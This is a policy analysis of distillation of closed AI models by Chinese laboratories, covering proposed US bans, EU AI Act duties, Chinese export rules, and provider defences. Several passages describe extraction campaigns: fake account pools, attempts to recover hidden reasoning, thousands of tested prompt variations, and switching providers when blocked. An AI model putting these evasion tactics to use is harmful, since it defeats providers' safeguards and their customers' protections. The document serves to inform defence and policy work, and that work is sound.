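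Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill for 2027 deals with second-hand distillation more directly. It would ban the Defense Department from using models associated with ten Chinese companies, and "derivative models" whose weights, parameters or training outputs come substantially from restricted models. The definition covers fine-tuning, distillation, merging and quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory.

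Cursor's Composer 2 would fall under the definition because it started from Kimi K2.5's weights. Inkling is harder to classify because K2.5's answers were only one part of its training. "Substantially" could refer to the share of training data, the computing power or the ability gained. Nvidia's Nemotron models might be more likely to be covered, since Lambert says they learned in large part from Chinese models' outputs. If they were, the Pentagon could have to stop using a model from America's main supplier of AI chips.

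The ban would apply to a product because of its Chinese ancestor, whether or not that ancestor had been distilled from Claude. Zhou's list of ten companies includes Baidu, Tencent and Huawei, which the September advisory does not accuse, and omits StepFun, which the advisory does accuse. A supplier therefore could not avoid the ban by proving that its Chinese teacher model had never been distilled from an American model.

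Both measures were proposals when Zhou described them in October. Congress was still weighing the contents of the defence bill on December 3, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026). The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then lapses.

### Free speech and a wider ban

Congress could also bar private companies from hosting or using Chinese models. Senator Josh Hawley proposed a ban on importing Chinese AI technology in January 2025. Unlike a purchasing rule, such a ban would restrict what private people may publish and receive, so opponents could challenge it under the First Amendment.

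They would first have to persuade a court that publishing weights is speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about encryption export controls, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code. Another appeals court agreed that code is speech in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), but it upheld an order barring a magazine from posting a program for decrypting DVDs, because the order concerned what the program did. Weights are a harder case than source code because people don't write them and can't read them. But people use weights to generate text, and in *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965) the Supreme Court protected Americans' right to receive political material from communist countries.

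The government would cite *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), in which the Supreme Court upheld a law that forced TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to American app stores and hosting services. The Court accepted the law because China could have obtained data on some 170 million American users. That reason applies less well to downloaded weights, because a company that runs Kimi on its own computers sends no data to Moonshot. The government would have to rely on another danger, such as hidden backdoors, or on distillation's harm to American companies.

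If a court applied the same test as in the TikTok case, the ban would have to serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech, and it could not burden much more speech than necessary. A ban based on distillation would be vulnerable on the second requirement, because the alleged wrong was over before most users downloaded the model and the government could act against the laboratory instead. The security argument is stronger, especially for power stations or hospitals, but it would apply equally to a Chinese model that had learned nothing from Claude.

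The government would weaken its position further by objecting to the content of the models' outputs. In the April memo, Kratsios complained that distillation can remove guardrails meant to keep outputs "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking". A ban defended on that ground would probably face strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test.

A law against hosting would be easier to enforce than one against use, because a few sites distribute most open models. It would also be closer to a ban on publishing. In 2024 the US Commerce Department stopped the Russian company Kaspersky from supplying antivirus software to Americans but did not penalise people who kept using it. The software soon became less useful without updates. A downloaded model keeps working, so a similar order against Moonshot would affect new users much more than existing ones.

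### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act does not prohibit using a model on the grounds that its maker trained it by distillation. It places duties on the provider of a general-purpose model, meaning the company that develops it and puts it on the EU market, wherever that company is based. Releasing a model for free can count as putting it on the market, so Moonshot can be a provider in Europe without an office there. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026.

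Providers normally have to write technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Those that publish their weights under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the first two duties. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 do not treat a licence as open-source if it requires some users to obtain a separate commercial licence, so K3 probably does not qualify.

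The exemption also ends if a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider must then test the model for serious dangers, reduce them, report incidents and protect the model against theft. A common estimate multiplies six operations by the number of parameters active for each token and by the number of training tokens. Moonshot gives 32 billion active parameters for K2.5 and about 30.5 trillion tokens, including those used for K2:

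6 × 32 billion × 30.5 trillion ≈ 5.9 × 10²⁴

K2.5 therefore appears to fall below the threshold, although the estimate leaves out reinforcement learning.

Under the guidelines, a developer who modifies someone else's model becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For K2.5, a third is about 2 × 10²⁴ operations. If the developer cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other general-purpose model. A developer who becomes a provider this way has duties only for the modification.

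Cursor would be well above this threshold. It said that K2.5 accounted for about a quarter of the computing used for Composer 2, so Cursor's own training took about three times as much as K2.5's, or about nine times the threshold. If Cursor's statement and the estimate for K2.5 are both right, the total for Composer 2 was about 2.3 × 10²⁵ operations, enough for a presumption of systemic risk under the Act.

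Most distillation would fall far below the threshold. DeepSeek used about 4.3 billion tokens to fine-tune Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter Qwen on R1's solutions, while Alibaba had trained the original on about 18 trillion. Because the number of parameters was the same, the ratio of computing power is roughly the ratio of tokens, or 0.02 percent for each pass through the data. DeepSeek would have needed about 6 trillion tokens to become the provider under this rule, yet it achieved a large gain in mathematics with far fewer. The guidelines call the one-third figure an indicative criterion, so the Commission could decide a particular case differently, but computing power is a poor measure of what a student model gained from its teacher.

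A European company that only downloads and runs a model usually has none of the provider's duties. It may acquire them if the maker has clearly excluded the EU market, as Tencent does in the licences for some of its Hunyuan models. Under the guidelines, a company that builds such a model into a product and sells it in the EU becomes the model's provider. It may also be in breach of the model's licence.

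### Chinese rules

Chinese officials defended distillation at the July talks in Chengdu but left open action against intellectual-property theft, according to an American official whose account is the only one available. The Chinese documents that Reuters reviewed encourage companies to use distillation but do not tell them to distill American models, according to AsiaOne. If China decided to punish the use of false accounts, it could reach Moonshot and Alibaba far more easily than an American court could. Foreign developers who had already downloaded the two companies' models would probably notice no difference.

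Export controls on Chinese models would matter more to those developers. In June and early July, officials from China's commerce ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance, Zhipu and others to discuss limiting foreign access to the most advanced models, including open ones. A Reuters report in the Straits Times, based on unnamed sources, says the limits might apply only to future models. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of a large AI conference in Shanghai, says laboratory leaders had felt no pressure to stop publishing their weights, but expresses doubt that this will last.

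On October 16 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's list of restricted or banned exports. *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (MOFCOM, 2026) requires companies to register exports of these technologies from that day until the final list takes effect. According to *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026), the draft covers large models that were trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, have more than 2 trillion parameters, or are among the ten most capable in the world. It would ban exports of models trained on what China classifies as "core data".

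The draft is lenient on open-weight models. It excludes technology that companies have already made public, so it would not affect K2.5 or older versions of Qwen. In ifeng's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), a ministry spokesperson promised automatic licences for new releases, which would let companies export almost as soon as they report. A social-media account linked to the state broadcaster said in October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had already registered and obtained the right to publish their models and license them abroad, though neither company had confirmed this.

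Private arrangements would face more control. Xie and Huang (2026) report in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* that installing a restricted model on computers abroad would count as a technology export, while selling access to it over the internet would not. A bank in Singapore that wanted its own copy of an unpublished Chinese model might therefore depend on a Chinese export licence, but it could query the model online without one.

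If China later stopped granting licences for open releases, downstream developers could no longer fine-tune new Chinese weights. They could still train on answers from the online services, subject to the services' terms, and keep using the weights they already had. Public comments on the draft closed on November 15. As proposed, it would let China stop the open release of future models without doing so now.

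### Whether stronger measures would work

Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, wants the US to sanction laboratories that commit fraud on an industrial scale but to keep distillation legal. He argues that a ban would be unenforceable, because any customer can turn a model's answers into training data, and that it would protect two or three leading companies at the expense of every other developer. He thinks the government already has the powers it needs, and expects sanctions to slow Chinese progress without stopping it, because the laboratories also do their own serious research.

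Uren expects disruption to have little effect because distillers share their suppliers with a much larger market. Students, programmers and resellers in China also pay for access to Claude through proxies, so the sellers of accounts, phone numbers and false identities would stay in business even if every laboratory stopped buying. He points out that the controls on Fable and Mythos would probably have prevented distillation, but only by preventing everyone from using the models. He believes anything milder would leave the market room to adapt.

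The two disagree more about political will than about methods. Uren also thinks acting against particular companies is more promising than a campaign against the whole market, and Anthropic has pointed out that Alibaba is listed in New York and does business in the US. But Uren doubts that the government would risk its trade relations with China, and the decision in June to leave DeepSeek off the Entity List supports his view. The November entry for Apex is some evidence against it, since it shows the administration will sometimes list part of a major Chinese technology company. However, Apex is a subsidiary in Singapore that Commerce suspects over chips, which makes it an easier target than Alibaba itself.

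Fedasiuk's distinction between fraud and distillation is the better basis for a rule, because the rule would punish conduct that investigators can prove from account records and leave ordinary developers alone. Uren is probably right about how much it would achieve. An Entity List entry might deter a company like Alibaba, which needs American chips and investors, more than a smaller laboratory that already gets computing power through intermediaries. Another objection, published in Lawfare, is that American penalties can't change the incentives inside China, where cities compete to subsidise AI companies' computing costs.

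For downstream developers, the choice between these policies mainly affects which models come out next. Penalties could lead Moonshot to distill less or publish fewer models, but they would not change what K2.5 has already learned. Under Fedasiuk's proposal, a developer who had no part in the fraud would not be held responsible for it.

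## Deciding where a restriction can still take effect

A restriction can take effect at six points in the chain that starts with the first query to the closed model and ends with the finished product. Some of these points come before the open model's weights are published, while a few companies still control everything the next developer needs. The rest come after publication, when anyone with a copy of the weights can make more and nobody can recall every copy.

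| Point | Who can act | Cost to lawful users | Effect once copies have spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the closed model | Its owner and resellers | Wrongly blocked requests, identity checks, hidden reasoning | None on published models, but limits what later ones learn |
| Training the intermediary | Its maker, chip and cloud suppliers, governments | Licences for data centres, later open models | None on published models, but can delay later ones |
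| Releasing the weights | The maker and its government | Fewer new open models | None on versions already released |
| Hosting | Download sites, cloud companies, governments | Loss of affordable access to large models | Partial, and greatest for models too large to run at home |
| Downstream training | The developer, its suppliers, governments | Record-keeping, fewer teachers | Weak, because training is private |
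| Deployment | Buyers and regulators | Replacing or rebuilding products | Real for visible products, little for private use |

### Defending access to the closed model

The closed model's owner can act first and needs no court or government. *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, covers one such effort. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that new defences had cut the number of reasoning tokens that distillers extract from Claude by about 90 to 99 percent. This figure does not measure the change in the number of exchanges.

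Anthropic now runs a two-stage classifier that looks for attempts to recover hidden reasoning, restricts the transfer of reasoning between models, conversations and accounts, and bans repeat offenders (Radar Digital, *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times*, 2026). It has closed tens of thousands of accounts, often within two hours of a campaign's start. A laboratory could still make about 250,000 exchanges in two hours at the peak rate that Anthropic reports for Alibaba.

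Anthropic attributes 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba. If such a cut left 1 to 10 percent of them, 1.5 to 15 million would remain, still more than the number of examples DeepSeek used for R1's students. Anthropic says in its September report that fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected produced significant gains in its own research. It doesn't say how many fewer, but the finding makes it hard to treat the remaining exchanges as harmless.

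Assuming 2,000 reasoning tokens per exchange, the total would have been 302 billion reasoning tokens, and the cut would leave between 3 and 30 billion. DeepSeek's examples came to about 4.3 billion tokens, including answers. A laboratory may also keep collecting as many answers and summaries as before, since the reported cut doesn't cover them. In Anthropic's own test, student models still learned a good deal from summaries alone.

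Cutting a student model's training data by 90 percent also rarely removes 90 percent of the benefit. If a student gains 2 points each time its data grows tenfold, a 90 percent cut lowers its score by 2 points and a 99 percent cut lowers it by 4. Real students vary in how much they gain, and long coding tasks may need more data than school mathematics, but the percentage cut in tokens should never be treated as the percentage cut in capability.

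According to Radar Digital, Anthropic admits that the figure comes from its own estimates, that it has not yet faced a highly sophisticated and persistent attempt to defeat all the defences together, and that it doesn't know how long the results will last. Anthropic can also count only the extraction it recognises, so a distiller who found an unnoticed route would make the defences look more effective than they are.

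OpenAI has since reported a comparable improvement, and its *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes a similar mix of model training, safeguards, detection and enforcement. In an internal test, attempts to extract reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0 percent of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 percent of the time with GPT-6.2 Astra, O'Shei reports. The average success rate can mislead, because distillers don't pick their methods at random. Anthropic describes one laboratory that tested more than 12,000 variations, most of which failed, and then built a larger campaign on those that worked.

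### What the defences cost other customers

The Frontier Model Forum notes that every method it lists for adversarial distillation also has harmless uses. A teacher may want to show a class a model's step-by-step working, and a software company may want one model to grade another's answers. In testimony to the US Senate in April, Toner (2026) described the general problem as a trade-off between preventing misuse and keeping products easy to use.

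Anthropic says its classifiers wrongly flag fewer than 0.1 percent of requests. 杨 (2026) reports in *Anthropic 推出新防护措施，模型蒸馏攻击窃取数据量最高降低 99%* that the company considers the system roughly as robust as the one that stops Claude from helping people make biological weapons. At a rate of 0.1 percent, someone who asks a few questions a day would rarely be blocked, but an automated agent that makes 500 requests in one job would have a 39 percent chance of at least one wrongful block if errors were independent. They probably aren't, so most customers would see fewer blocks than this, and people whose ordinary work resembles distillation would see more.

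Customers can also pay for requests that Anthropic blocks by mistake. Since September 24 it has charged for certain requests blocked before Claude answers, including some blocked as distillation. It also acknowledges that some developers had to change their software to work with the new limits. O'Shei objects to hiding reasoning, arguing that customers pay for those tokens and that a reasoning trace is often the first sign that an agent is about to do something destructive. Although traces can misrepresent what a model is doing, his objection has some force because a summary gives customers even less to check.

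A provider can instead alter its answers so that they teach less, as American security agencies recommended in September for suspected distillers. Allouah and colleagues model this as a game. Each possible answer has a value v, which measures how much a student would learn from it. The provider makes an answer rarer the more it would teach, and the student then gives the most useful of the published answers extra weight in training:

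provider's share of an answer ∝ original share × exp(−λv)

student's weight on an answer ∝ provider's share × exp(ηv)

Here λ is the strength of the defence and η the strength of the student's preference for useful answers. Suppose half of all answers are useful, with v = 1, and the rest have v = 0. Setting λ = 1 cuts the useful share of the provider's released answers from 50 to 27 percent. If the student trains on everything equally, useful answers make up 27 percent of its training. With η = 2, they make up 73 percent, although the student has fewer of them than it would without the defence.

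Against the best existing defences, student models that chose their examples this way scored roughly 50 percent higher on mathematics tests, in relative terms, than those that did not. Allouah and colleagues call this a lower limit on what leaks, because a real distiller could also ask new questions. The defences also slowed the generation of answers on GSM8K, which took 2.9 times as long with the strongest earlier method and 1.6 times as long with the one they propose. A provider that applied either to everyone would make honest customers wait longer, so it makes more sense to alter answers only for accounts that already look suspicious.

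### When only one provider defends itself

A distiller who loses access to one closed model can turn to another. Anthropic says Zhipu gave up trying to distill computer-security skills from Claude Fable because of that model's safeguards. Zhipu's staff then switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and to another American company's leading model, which they judged easier targets. The other company's model became the main teacher, while Opus 4.6 mostly graded its answers.

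How much a student loses by switching teachers depends on how much better the first teacher was. With the recovery formula used earlier and an r of 0.6, a student that starts at 40 reaches 70 by learning from a closed model that scores 90. If that provider blocks it and it switches to a rival's model that scores 85, it reaches 67, a loss of only 3 points. If the two providers coordinate to block it and the best open-weight teacher scores 75, it reaches 61. It then loses 9 points but keeps 21 of the 30 it gained from the first teacher.

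A provider that defends itself alone can still protect its lead in a few subjects where it has an ability its rivals lack, but it can do little to protect abilities that all the leading models share. If the best closed model scores 60 on a difficult research task, its rival scores 20 and the student starts at 10, a student that closes 60% of the gap to its teacher reaches 40 with the first model and 16 with the second.

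The NSA, CISA and FBI say that Chinese companies distilling models spread their requests over several providers and routes, switch automatically when one blocks them, and check the quality of the responses to detect countermeasures. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* dates the earliest activity in one campaign to the first week of July, while the campaigns against Claude were still running. This was before Anthropic blocked laboratories in the autumn, so OpenAI was not just a fallback for them.

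Providers can reduce switching by telling one another which accounts and networks they have caught. Account names alone are not enough, because a banned company can move to other accounts. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba's traffic soon moved to a second pool, and some accounts in that pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Anthropic now tries to trace such accounts to an organisation before it acts. Each provider also has to protect its older models or retire them, and retiring them hurts customers who have built products on them.

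### Limiting the training of the intermediary

A laboratory that has the answers still needs computing power to train on them. The US government can limit access to that power without knowing where the data came from. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on November 19 requires a licence before Chinese companies can access large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips in data centres abroad.

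*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters story carried by The Business Times, gives the first account from the Chinese side of how these measures are working, based on unnamed sources. According to the story, Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from about six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing power. Zhipu had planned to release GLM-5.5, with roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November. One source said that better safeguards against distillation had contributed to a delay, and that the chip rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

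This evidence suggests that Anthropic's and OpenAI's defences have had some effect, and it is useful because it comes from neither company. But it is one unnamed person's explanation for a late model, and American restrictions are a convenient excuse for a delay. The Moonshot forecast is about chips, not distillation, and depends on a complete loss of access that had not happened when Reuters reported the forecast.

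The two measures can reinforce each other. A training run takes as long as the computing it needs divided by the computing available each month. If a laboratory loses its teacher and needs 1.5 times as much computing to reach the same result, and can rent only two-thirds as much, a three-month run takes

3 × 1.5 ÷ (2/3) = 6.75 months

Neither measure alone would have delayed GLM-5.5 by more than 4.5 months. But a laboratory can also settle for a smaller or weaker model. On November 23 Zhipu released GLM-5.4, built on an existing 750-billion-parameter model, and said a new design let it match models three or four times that size. If that is right, developers who build on Zhipu's models have lost less than the delay to GLM-5.5 suggests.

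Chip limits also slow all Chinese laboratories equally, whether or not they queried Claude, and data centres in other countries lose customers or have to apply for licences. An Entity List entry is more selective. *AI Distillation Attacks*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, argues that an entry would also discourage cloud companies and chip distributors from dealing with the listed laboratory.

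### What a delay can achieve

Since later models can replace lost sources and copies can't be recalled, a realistic aim is to delay the capability. A downstream developer's wait consists of the time from the closed model to the intermediary's release, plus the time from that release to the downstream model.

Suppose a closed provider releases a model on January 1, 2027, and a foreign laboratory distills it and publishes an intermediary six months later, on July 1. A downstream model can take about six more months, since Moonshot published Kimi K2.5 in January 2026 and Thinking Machines released Inkling in mid-July. The downstream model would then appear on January 1, 2028. If restrictions stretch the time to the intermediary from six months to 12, the intermediary appears on January 1, 2028 and the downstream model on July 1, 2028. The total wait grows from 12 months to 18.

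A closed provider that improves its model every six months would be three generations ahead at the end instead of two. It would earn more from each generation before cheaper copies appear, and anyone who has to prepare for a dangerous new capability would have six more months to do so.

The first interval can also be far shorter. Anthropic says MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. If the agencies are right that Moonshot used Claude Fable 5 for Kimi K3, at most two weeks passed between the two releases. Defences that a provider adds a month after launch would miss such a campaign.

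A delay also slows only the developers who wait for the intermediary model. Others may use the previous version, another laboratory's model or, if they can afford to, their own research. The start-up in the example might do this and finish on time with a somewhat weaker model.

People disagree about how much a delay of months matters. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that Chinese laboratories make lasting gains from each generation of American models they distill, just as AI is starting to speed up AI research, so the effects of an early delay would compound. In Interconnects, Lambert reports the opposite argument from the investor Kevin Xu, who thinks laboratories that depend on distillation may never learn the techniques they need to take the lead. On Xu's view, cutting them off would help American companies at first but could make their rivals stronger later.

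Both arguments rest on forecasts. Xu's is weaker for Moonshot, Zhipu and DeepSeek because they already do substantial research of their own and would presumably do more anyway as they caught up. The CNAS argument holds only if distillation supplies abilities that speed up research, which is more likely for long coding tasks than for general knowledge.

### Release and hosting

The developer of the intermediary model decides whether to publish its weights, and China's government could block publication. No American authority has similar control over what a Chinese laboratory uploads. Withholding the weights would affect every lawful user of open models, whether or not the model they use had learned from a closed one. Existing products would keep working, but Sequoia Capital points out that they would fall behind.

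Hosts can still restrict a model after its release by removing it or refusing to run it. This mostly affects new users, and it works best on large models, because few people can run them themselves. At one byte per parameter, GLM-5.4's 750 billion parameters take up 750 gigabytes, which requires at least ten processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each. A small company that can't afford these depends on a host.

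When a host removes a large intermediary model, the smaller students distilled from it remain in circulation. A student with 7 billion parameters can run on a laptop and can retain much of its teacher's knowledge of a narrow subject. Other developers may also have published collections of the intermediary's answers by then. Hosting limits are therefore most useful in the first days after release, before these students exist, but a host is least likely to have good evidence of distillation that early.

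Lambert expects broad restrictions to mainly harm Western academics and small companies. He doesn't expect Congress to ban open models outright, but he worries about vague liability and paperwork that small open-source contributors, unlike large companies, cannot manage. He says that no other models could immediately replace the Chinese ones, because building a new open model and getting people to adopt it takes more than six months. By then, many researchers would have moved to closed platforms or other subjects.

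Lambert has a stake in this because he worked on the research institute Ai2's Olmo models, which he says learned from a mixture of open and closed models. His warning also assumes that nearly all Chinese open-weight models would disappear, whereas the US measures proposed by early December would mainly restrict government purchases. But the obvious substitutes, Inkling and Nvidia's Nemotron models, support his point because they learned from Chinese models. A rule that also covered descendants of Chinese models could remove these replacements along with the originals.

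He would rather not use the word "distillation" for fraud at all, and suggests "jailbreaking" or "abuse" for what the accused laboratories do. The distinction matters because a host or university that hears only that distillation is an attack may forbid ordinary work, such as training a small model on the answers of an openly licensed one.

### Downstream training and deployment

A government could forbid training on a listed model's answers, but it would usually learn of a violation only from a leak, an inspection or the developer's own account. Thinking Machines named Kimi K2.5 voluntarily. If doing so had exposed it to a penalty, the company would have had a reason to write only "open-weight models". A ban at this point could therefore remove the best evidence of later hops while preventing few of them.

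Suppliers have slightly more influence. A cloud company that provides the fine-tuning service can see which published weights a customer loads, and an investor can ask for a list of teacher models before investing. Neither can easily detect a text file of answers from an intermediary model. Most of the burden would fall on honest developers, who would keep the records and give up the restricted teachers.

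A buyer can enforce a restriction more easily, because a product on sale is visible and its supplier wants the contract. A government department, hospital or bank can require a record of a product's sources and refuse products without one. Unlike a restriction at any earlier point, this works however many copies of the intermediary exist. But it doesn't take the capability away from anyone, and it may not affect a company that uses a model internally or sells only abroad.

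Buyers should ask different questions depending on which risks concern them. Sequoia argues that publishing a model's weights does not prove it has no hidden backdoor, and that this risk may be acceptable in consumer products but not in defence or critical infrastructure. A model's ancestry is relevant to the risk of a backdoor, but it is a poor guide to ordinary safety. Testing would show that Inkling refuses more harmful requests than Kimi K2.5, but a buyer who looked only at ancestry might reject both.

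### Paying for access to American teachers

Sequoia proposes that American laboratories sell training rights to companies in the West and allied countries, so that downstream developers have less reason to use these intermediaries. Thinking Machines, for example, could lawfully learn from a Chinese model but had no equivalent way to learn from GPT or Claude. Buyers could release the models they train openly or keep them private. The laboratories would verify buyers and could meter and audit their use, limit it to particular abilities, exclude the most sensitive work in biology and computer security, and offer models somewhat behind their best. Enforcement against foreign distillation would continue.

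Sequoia invests in model companies, so it could profit if they had cheaper access to strong teacher models. That is a reason to check its argument. The argument has a sound basis in the terms that closed providers set, but the claim about dependence is less precise, since Sequoia says only that most American AI start-ups "seem to be" using Chinese weights somewhere.

A provider and a developer may be unable to agree on a price. The provider will sell only if the fee exceeds the profit it expects to lose to the new competitor, and the developer will pay no more than the licence's added value over a free Chinese teacher model. If the provider expects to lose $50 million and the developer gains $20 million, no fee suits both. Sequoia anticipates that a voluntary market might not develop, and suggests that the government could then require providers to grant such access as a condition of major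 federal AI contracts. Providers would no doubt resist, because they would be helping to train their competitors' models.

The product would also have to be more useful for training other models than the free alternative, not just score higher. A licensed model that returned only answers and summaries of its reasoning could teach less than a weaker open model that shows its reasoning in full. The provider could return the full reasoning too, but it would then be selling what it now spends heavily to hide.

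The delay before a model becomes available for training is harder to set. If a Chinese laboratory can publish a comparable intermediary after six months, few developers will pay for a teacher that trails the frontier by a year. If the licensed teacher trails by three months and a buyer publishes its student's weights, the audit ends and Chinese laboratories can learn from that student three months earlier than they could on their own. Sequoia leaves the length of the delay open, but no length avoids both problems unless buyers keep their models private, which would give up much of the benefit to open research.

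Excluding biology and computer security would not remove all the danger if Anthropic is right that general reasoning also improves a student model's performance in those fields. A licence could require safety training and testing before release, which nobody can require of a covert distiller. But anyone could later retrain the published weights to remove the refusals. Small universities might not qualify as verified buyers, or might not be able to pay.

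The proposal is most convincing for private models sold to customers who care about a model's origin. Under the Senate's proposed ban on Chinese models and their derivatives, a defence supplier could not safely use a product that learned substantially from Kimi. A licensed American teacher would be worth paying for even if it were no better than Kimi and came out no earlier, because the supplier could show the Pentagon where its model came from.
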